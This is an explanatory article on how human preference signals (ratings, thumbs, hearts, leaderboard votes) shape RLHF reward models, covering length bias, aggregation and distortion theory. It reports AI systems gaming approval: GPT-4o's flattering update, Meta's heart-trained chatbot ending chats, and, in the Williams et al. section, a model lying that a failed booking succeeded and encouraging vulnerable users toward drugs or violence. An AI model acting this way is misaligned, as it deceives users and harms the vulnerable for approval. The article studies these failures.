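| Not asked | | Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

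Length had the strongest association with approval. Praise had almost none, so phrases such as "great question" do not seem to win approval on their own. But a count of stock phrases would miss subtler flattery, such as an answer that endorses a bad idea.

After each conversation, participants also rated the qualities of the opening answer they had liked best. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual and covering more viewpoints, and answers with lists as more helpful. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with how factual an answer seemed. These links are weak (standardised coefficients below 0.10), but they are consistent with people inferring quality from visible cues.

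Chen and colleagues do not show that length itself caused the higher ratings. The median answer was only 57 words long, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of answers mid-sentence. Among answers this short, a longer one may well be more complete. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to show people versions of an answer that contain the same facts in different numbers of words. Chen and colleagues also had no independent check of accuracy, so they cannot tell how strongly raters would still favor longer answers if the raters knew which answers were right.

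### Why the link depends on the measure

People who say factual accuracy matters most to them should give it more credit than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this for all seven attributes, and the results depended on how they measured each attribute.

| How they measured the attribute | Average extra credit from people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| The single text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 points |
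| All twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of it | 0.33 points |
| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 points |

The figures come from one statistical model containing all three measures. The text features gave a similar result when tested alone (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). People who put factual answers first did not favour answers with many names and numbers, but they did favour models that other people had found factual.

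Counting names and numbers is a poor way to measure factual content, and the researchers found that most of their text features barely matched the perceptions they were meant to capture, so the first row does not show that people don't know what they want. The result in the last row is fairly specific to the attribute. When the researchers paired each priority with other people's views of a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs.

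But other people's perceptions can also be wrong. If most participants think a model is factual because it writes at length, someone who values facts and chooses that model will appear to have chosen a factual one. The last measure also averages many people's views, which makes it less noisy than features of a single answer. So the study shows that people's stated priorities match the qualities participants perceive in models, which may not match the models' real qualities.

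Asking people to explain their choices would not reveal a length bias. Participants' stated reasons were closely related to the qualities they perceived, but only weakly to text features such as length. NVIDIA's raters also seldom mentioned style in their written reasons.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who leaned towards asking for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, even when the researchers counted only earlier requests. The researchers found that 24% of participants had asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once and 7% for shorter ones, though their search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

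People differ considerably in how much they reward length. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher, measured against each person's own ratings. This effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter answers. It also varied by the same amount between conversations with the same person, so the shorter answer would have the advantage in roughly one conversation in six. A correction that removes length from the reward equally for everyone would ignore these differences.

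It is hard to tell who belongs to the 9%. When the researchers estimated how much credit each person gives to length, once from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. A general model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's specific complaints raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11.

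## Thumbs, votes and behaviour of users

Researchers recruited most of the people who judged answers in the studies so far. Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions and may later find out whether the advice worked. But they follow no guidelines, often see only one answer, and choose whether to give feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction.

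### How sincere clicks can mislead

Suppose a plain-spoken chatbot gives 10,000 answers and satisfies the user with 80% of them. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time. Dissatisfied users click thumbs down 5% of the time, because annoyance is a stronger reason to click. A gushing chatbot satisfies users with only 70% of its answers, but its warmth makes satisfied users click thumbs up 3% of the time.

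| | Plain chatbot | Gushing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying answers | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 210 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 150 |
| Thumbs-up rate | 44% | 58% |

Every click is sincere, yet the worse chatbot looks better. The general rule is

odds of thumbs up = odds of satisfaction × (click rate if satisfied / click rate if dissatisfied)

For the plain chatbot this gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and for the gushing one 2.33 × 0.6 = 1.4. More data would not help, because a million answers would produce the same rates. The developer would still rank the chatbots correctly if the ratio of click rates were the same for both, but the ranking can go wrong when a change to the chatbot also changes who clicks. The developer could measure this effect by picking users at random and persuading nearly all of them to answer.

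### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says its offline tests generally looked good, and users who got the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

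OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs up should get more of them whether its answers have become better or only more flattering, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that people were also more likely to return daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

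By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The users who complained most loudly were also a self-selected group, so we can't tell from their complaints or the trial what share of all users disliked the update.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

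OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the problem, but it did not blame thumbs data alone. It published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't isolate the signal's effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. But they also report that the restored version, from March, was among those that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain sycophancy in the March version. OpenAI's first account does describe thumbs as a regular part of training, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

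### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta describe training on user reactions in much more detail. They fitted a reward model to a million chatbot messages to predict whether each would receive a heart, counting no reaction as a zero. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like the product may both give hearts and come back. Behaviour also doesn't reliably show what people would choose if asked. In PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, the two agreed only 30% to 39% of the time.

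The team then trained a chatbot on hearts and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested versions with different reward weights on live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% increase has a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, so this interval is too narrow if some users sent many prompts.

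The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. They may be thanking the chatbot for the whole exchange, but the reward model treats the heart as a rating of the last message only. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Answer length hardly changed, so a check for length bias would not have detected these changes.

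Counting a missing heart as a zero also meant that the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely give them a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues say they maintained helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety declined somewhat. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the overall gain is weak evidence of better answers to, for example, tax questions.

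### Public voting sites

Voting sites show people two answers and hide the models' names so that brands don't influence the votes. The French government runs one, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and votes. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used. The site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French.

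Voters need no account and receive no pay. Termignon and colleagues say voters tend to be people interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026. The site collects no demographic information, so nobody can check whether one group is driving a result or reweight the votes to match the population. An influx of students could change the rankings even if the models stayed the same. Visitors may also ask short questions to test the models instead of bringing real tasks, and because the site publishes prompts, they have reason not to enter confidential work.

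Termignon and colleagues warn that answers may win votes because they are longer, more confident, chattier or have more emoji, even if their information is no better. A faster answer may also seem more reliable, they warn. The site shows both answers together once they are ready, but the team thinks differences in generation time could still affect people's attention. They did not measure the effects of style or speed. They add that some people may vote without reading both answers.

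In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated the effect of style on Chatbot Arena, the site whose votes Wen and colleagues used for training. They recalculated its rankings to allow for length, headings, bold text and lists. On hard prompts, according to LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT's model for first place and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Newer models have since replaced these, but the change suggests that presentation had been affecting the rankings. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too*, extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, an effect that compar:IA's team could only warn about.

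Once votes affect a model's reputation, developers have a reason to train for them. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Votes can also be insincere. Huang et al. (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, studied attackers who consistently vote for or against one model, and worked with the site on defences such as logins. compar:IA does not require logins, so that more people will take part, but this leaves it without one of those defences.

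Votes on discussion forums are weaker evidence of what people want from chatbots. *Too Good to Be Real* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Among answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable phrasing and slightly less explicit reasoning. But most forum voters did not ask the question, and an answer posted early has longer to collect votes. Someone who enjoys a witty reply on Reddit may also want something different from a chatbot.

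### Complaints and praise in conversation

Users' follow-up messages can also contain feedback. "Could you label the y-axis?" suggests that the first chart was missing something. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled such feedback in 108 conversations from two datasets. WildChat offered free chatbot access in exchange for the logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. Nearly all the feedback was labelled negative, but that label covers requests for more information, which a satisfied user might also make.

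These reactions are far more common than hearts but harder to identify. The two researchers who labelled them agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, which they used for a larger analysis, found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Satisfaction may be even harder to judge. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, people who rated the quality of interactions agreed with a kappa of 0.13, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*.

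Rewarding models for user praise can be dangerous. In both datasets, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for complying with harmful requests, to encourage the models to continue.

Complaints often explain what went wrong, which ought to make them more useful, but training on answers written with their help had mixed results in one study. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models with 7 billion parameters on each set. Compared with using the prompt alone, including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 mostly short questions, but lowered them in all four on the harder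 WildBench.

Whether a user's complaint appears to improve an answer may depend on who is judging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that AI judges often fail to recognise the improvement. The team planted errors in good answers, for example by cutting a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then wrote a user's complaint about each error, and two other setups tried to repair the answer, one with the complaint and one without. The team also tested real complaints. In LMSYS cases, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it could not.

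| Source of the complaint | Model making the repair | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real user | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real user | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The team looked at cases where only the repair made with the complaint had worked. For planted errors, an AI judge preferred the working repair 81% of the time when Qwen had made it, but only 55% when Gemini had. For real complaints, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 34% for Gemini. The judge could call a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the faulty answer in the rest.

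The planted errors are good evidence that AI judges miss valid corrections, but they can't show how often real users are right, because the complaints about them were correct by design. For the real complaints, another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its kappa with human checks was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The 34% could therefore reflect mistakes by either judge. The team also left out about half of the real feedback because it did not apply to everyone with the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. Complaints can help a model repair an answer, but a developer still has to work out which ones are correct and apply to other users.

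### Training only for approval

Meta balanced hearts against other rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when approval is the main reward. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

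The model learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of a chatbot's answers, and approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 20% to 90% once the chatbot tells them what they want to hear. Overall approval rises from 69.0% to 70.4%, which looks like a modest improvement. Approval among ordinary users doesn't fall as long as the model can distinguish the two groups from the conversation. A model judged by paid raters usually has no information about its raters, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

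Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

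Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, not how often real people give it. The descriptions of vulnerable users also included a hint that they were gullible, though the team reports the same result without it. Meta's goodbyes and OpenAI's flattery are milder examples involving real users, and neither company has published evidence that its model singled out vulnerable people.

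An average approval rate would be a poor way to find out how a model affects a small group of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused those signs. Even if all of these users switched from disapproving to approving, the overall rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer would have to look at their conversations separately.

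## What training does with inconsistent judgements

A recorded comparison doesn't show whether the rater misclicked, picked the longer answer out of habit or held a sincere minority view. These cases affect the reward model differently, and more data corrects for only some of them.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but slips reverse 20% of the judgements. If p is the share who prefer A and e is the rate of slips, the share of recorded choices for A is

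recorded share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

In this example, that gives 74%. The Bradley-Terry score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, as it would at any slip rate below 50%. With β at 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy writes A 2.8 times as often as B instead of 9 times. A developer can offset this by lowering β. Slips also make each comparison less informative. For a nearly even pair, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to be equally certain which answer is ahead, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% slip rate.

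Slips can change how answers rank if raters make them more often on some answers than on others. Say raters compare A and B only with a third answer, C, and without slips A would beat C 90% of the time and B would 80% of the time. If A is highly technical and raters slip on 20% of its comparisons but none of B's, A's win rate drops to 74% and B ranks above it.

The number of comparisons also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The benefit of optimising against these small models, as scored by the large one, grew roughly with

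√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may drift from its starting model, measured by KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further drift brings little benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. More data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 11%.

The formula fitted about as well when the team added random errors to the labels. But these errors had no consistent direction, so the experiment didn't test the effect of biased raters.

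### Bias survives any amount of data

To represent a bias towards length, add a term to the score that raters act on:

rater's score = quality + b × length

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but raters add 0.8 to B's score because it is longer. If they judged by quality alone, they would choose A 62% of the time. With the length bonus, B leads by 0.3 and they choose A only 43% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 33% to 52%, so the developer cannot tell which answer raters choose more often. After 10,000, it runs from 41.6% to 43.5%, so the developer can be confident that raters choose B more often, even though A is better.

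Optimisation then magnifies the error. With β at 0.1, B's lead of 0.3 becomes odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. The policy can also write answers longer than any the raters saw, which receive a larger bonus.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for agreement with a user's false belief. Under the best policy, the change in how often any trait appears is

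change = covariance of the trait with exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β)

with both quantities measured over the starting model's answers. A trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse the false belief, and each scores 0.3 higher than an answer that corrects it. The share of endorsing answers rises to 37% with β at 1, and to 90% with β at 0.1.

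Average scores can be misleading when optimisation is strong. If all the correcting answers score 1, while 95% of the endorsing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2, correcting answers score much higher on average. Under gentle optimisation (β = 1), the share of endorsing answers falls from 30% to 17%. Under strong optimisation (β = 0.1), it rises to 99.8%, because the model almost always gives one of the few endorsing answers that score 2. A developer who checked only average scores, or tested only gentle optimisation, would miss this rise.

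Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing what the user said and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers increased agreement on those questions as N grew, and reduced it on the others.

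This is good evidence for the amplification step but weaker evidence that human raters caused the bias, because public reward models may also learn from AI judgements. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters who write their own prompts add more of this bias, since they may share the misconception in the prompt, but they did not test this.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Differences between people cause problems even if nobody makes a mistake. One example has two groups of users, with the benefit of each answer scored from 0 to 1.

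| | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone chooses the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of comparisons with B and scores 0.41 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy produces A 58 times as often as B, although B benefits people more on average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which saves most users a little time but could deprive a few of the chance to afford college.

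Such an outcome is fair if the raters have the authority to decide by vote, but the comparisons are misleading if the developer wants to know what benefits users. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the strongest preferences is also risky, since a few people with extreme views could then decide what everyone gets.

Inconsistent choices can actually help here. Suppose people choose by a Bradley-Terry rule of their own:

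P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × difference in benefit))

where s measures how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more. With s at 4, the majority in the table picks A only 60% of the time, because its preference is slight, while the minority picks B 96% of the time. B then wins 62% of all comparisons. With s at 20, the majority picks A 88% of the time and A wins again, with 53%. People who waver when they care little reveal how much they care, and perfectly consistent people do not.

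Strong preferences still count for less than they would in an average. The earlier paper *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) showed that, under certain statistical assumptions, the pooled fit multiplies each person's preferences by the typical variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone who is evenly torn and about 0.05 for someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time. Because a confident person's preferences are also larger, the product levels off instead of falling to zero, so each person's influence has a ceiling, somewhat as in a vote. The paper's conclusion that the fit ignores the most confident people altogether therefore does not quite follow from its formula.

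### A third answer can reverse the order

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If raters judge all three pairs equally often, each answer's expected wins against the other two are:

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rates gives B a score of 1.55, A a score of 1.24 and C a score of 0.

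| Comparison | Actual rate | Rate the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three rates, so the model's scores are a compromise, and they put B first. Without C, the only comparison left is A against B, and A comes first. Including C, which nobody ranks first, therefore changes the winner from A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with five people ranking colours, to argue that reward models can override a clear majority. Still, B is a defensible winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last.

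Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, the fitted scores rank answers by their average rate of winning. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had, since otherwise adjusting that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every other answer, so it must also have more actual wins.

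The rule applies whenever something that affects the judgements is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. For example, a reward model trained on all of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data isn't given information about which of the two standards a rater applied. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

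| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of jailbreaks, presumably because that answer was helpful enough to outweigh its harmfulness.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses the last condition, which a real network meets only approximately. In the three-answer case, if the numbers of comparisons are unequal, A comes first when raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they judge each of the other pairs. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which pairs to show, even if the raters' opinions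 stay the same.

Borda count also rewards insincere judgements. If A's supporters pretended to rank B last, A would come first, because it would still have 1.2 wins while B would have only 0.8 and C would have 1.0. Paid raters seldom know enough about the other answers and raters to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### How much average benefit training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss of benefit as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a policy could achieve to the average benefit of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means the trained policy could deliver only half the achievable benefit.

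If each person judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

even with unlimited data. Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this minimum. When there is no limit on drift, its distortion is at most the square of the same expression.

| s | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
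| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A small example shows where the unavoidable part comes from. Suppose s is 4 and 17% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 83% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority chooses the special answer 98% of the time and the majority chooses it 40% of the time, so the special answer wins half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two other answers are also even, because everyone is indifferent between them. The special answer's average benefit is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others, but no algorithm could find it from these comparisons because every answer wins half the time.

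RLHF can do far worse when raters judge answers that the model seldom writes. Suppose almost every comparison sets A or B against C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. The fit then depends mainly on how A and B did against C, and it can put A and B in the wrong order. The limit on drift stops the policy from switching to C, so the policy has to choose between A and B, which raters seldom compared directly. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with s.

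### Whether pooling works well enough

These are worst cases, and developers have trained useful models on pooled comparisons for years. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new raters nearly as well as those of the raters they were trained on. There are also theoretical reasons for optimism. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers by average benefit if people's differences from the average behave like the same random noise for every answer. Aouad and colleagues showed that if those differences are symmetric, the majority chooses whichever of two answers has the higher average benefit. The differences in the Pell Grant example are not symmetric, because a few students gain a great deal and nobody loses much.

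*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF more directly. Haghtalab, who helped derive the exponential result, is a co-author. The paper shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the starting model writes. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. A plain-language summary of the paper describes the result as a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", but the bound supports that only when s is small. With s at 10, even the best method could lose four fifths of the achievable benefit. The defence is also weaker for teams that reuse public comparisons of other models' answers, a common source of mismatch.

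*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the voting problems largely disappear because each pair usually has only one label. It proves that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other answer. But with one label per pair, an answer "beats" another if a single rater preferred it. In the three-answer case above, if a different person judges each pair, the labels put B first 40% of the time and A first only 36% of the time, even though most people prefer A to each of the others. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a loop with no winner. The theorem guarantees that the result of training matches the recorded labels, but a single label per pair is a poor record of what most people want. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it is likely to score answers by their average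 rate of winning, which is the Borda count again.

Measured losses are much smaller than the worst cases. Aouad and colleagues simulated a population with AI personas based on real people, and found that the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*) used real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one comparison, trained on these comparisons, and measured the benefit with other people's ratings. Their main pooled method was Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats on average. This method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion.

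| | Coffee, distortion for the worst-off group | Chatbot answers, distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Pooled training | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Training that takes account of groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The simulated comparisons always followed the ratings, so s was infinite and the theory set no limit on the loss. Even so, the worst-off group could have gained only 28% more from a coffee policy chosen for it. Pooled training increased the average benefit across all coffee drinkers but reduced it for several groups, and the worst-off group would have done better with a random coffee. The team chose some groups for their unusual tastes, so these figures do not describe a typical group.

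For the chatbot column, Claude Haiku 4.5 imitated sixteen kinds of reader and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Pooling clearly beat random choice, partly because two of the answers were wrong and few of the simulated readers preferred them. Pooled training is therefore good at removing answers that nearly everyone considers bad. It does worse at choosing among the acceptable answers that remain, where reward models often give firm scores even though raters are divided.

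### What comparisons cannot identify

A developer needs to know the cause of disagreement to decide how to respond to it, and ordinary comparisons do not record the cause. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between two answers can arise in at least three situations.

| Situation | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | "No preference" option |
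|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50/50 | Changes half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Two camps with firm, opposite views | 50/50 | Never changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50/50 | Changes half the time | Everyone uses it |

Averaging makes sense in the first case. In the second, the developer might give the two camps different answers. In the third, either answer will do, or the model could ask the user for more detail. Collecting more forced choices from anonymous raters would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same data.

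Less even splits are also ambiguous. If 70% of raters choose A, the share of judgements with no real preference behind them could be anything from 0% to 60%. Adding a "no preference" option measures this share directly. Asking the same people twice measures how much of the disagreement is stable:

stable part = disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves

When judgements split 70 to 30, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If people contradict themselves on 20% of repeated judgements, stable differences between people account for the other 22 points, or about half of the disagreement.

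Saravanan and colleagues tested these formulas only on synthetic data that met their assumptions. One assumption is that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying view is fixed, so someone who remembers their earlier choice and repeats it would look more settled than they are. Estimates for a single pair also need many repeated answers. If 64 people are each asked twice about one pair, the 95% margin of error on the stable part could be as much as 12 points, so developers would do better to estimate it for whole categories of prompts.

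Asking people to pick the best of three answers can distinguish patterns of disagreement that pairwise comparisons can't, without tracking who gave which judgement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations. In one, all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair. But when people pick the best of the three, each answer gets a third of the votes in the first population, while in the second A and C get half each and B gets none.

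None of these extra questions measures how much an answer benefits someone, so they would not resolve the Pell Grant case. Repeating a question also cannot distinguish a stable taste from a stable bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will look as consistent as one with a considered view.

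## Correcting biases and discounting unreliable judgements

When raters check a dose of medicine or apply a developer's guidelines, one answer in each comparison is better, and a judgement that favours the other is an error. A developer can try to remove such errors by collecting more judgements, dropping careless raters, giving some raters more weight, changing the training loss, or subtracting a known bias from the reward. Each method relies on an assumption about the errors, and none suits questions where the developer wants to know how opinion is divided.

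### More judgements of each pair

Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time and raters err independently. A majority vote of three is right when all three are right (42% of comparisons) or exactly two are (another 42%), so its accuracy is 84%. A majority vote of five is right 90% of the time.

Collecting judgements on new pairs may help training more than spending the same money on repeated judgements of the same pairs. Errors at a rate e multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)², so four single judgements at 75% accuracy are worth about one error-free comparison. Majority votes of three reduce the multiple to 2.1, but each vote requires three judgements, so matching one error-free comparison takes about 6.3 judgements. This calculation assumes that new prompts and answers cost little and that the reward model generalises from one pair to others. Repeated judgements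 are more useful for test sets, where each label has to be right, and for estimating how reliable the raters are.

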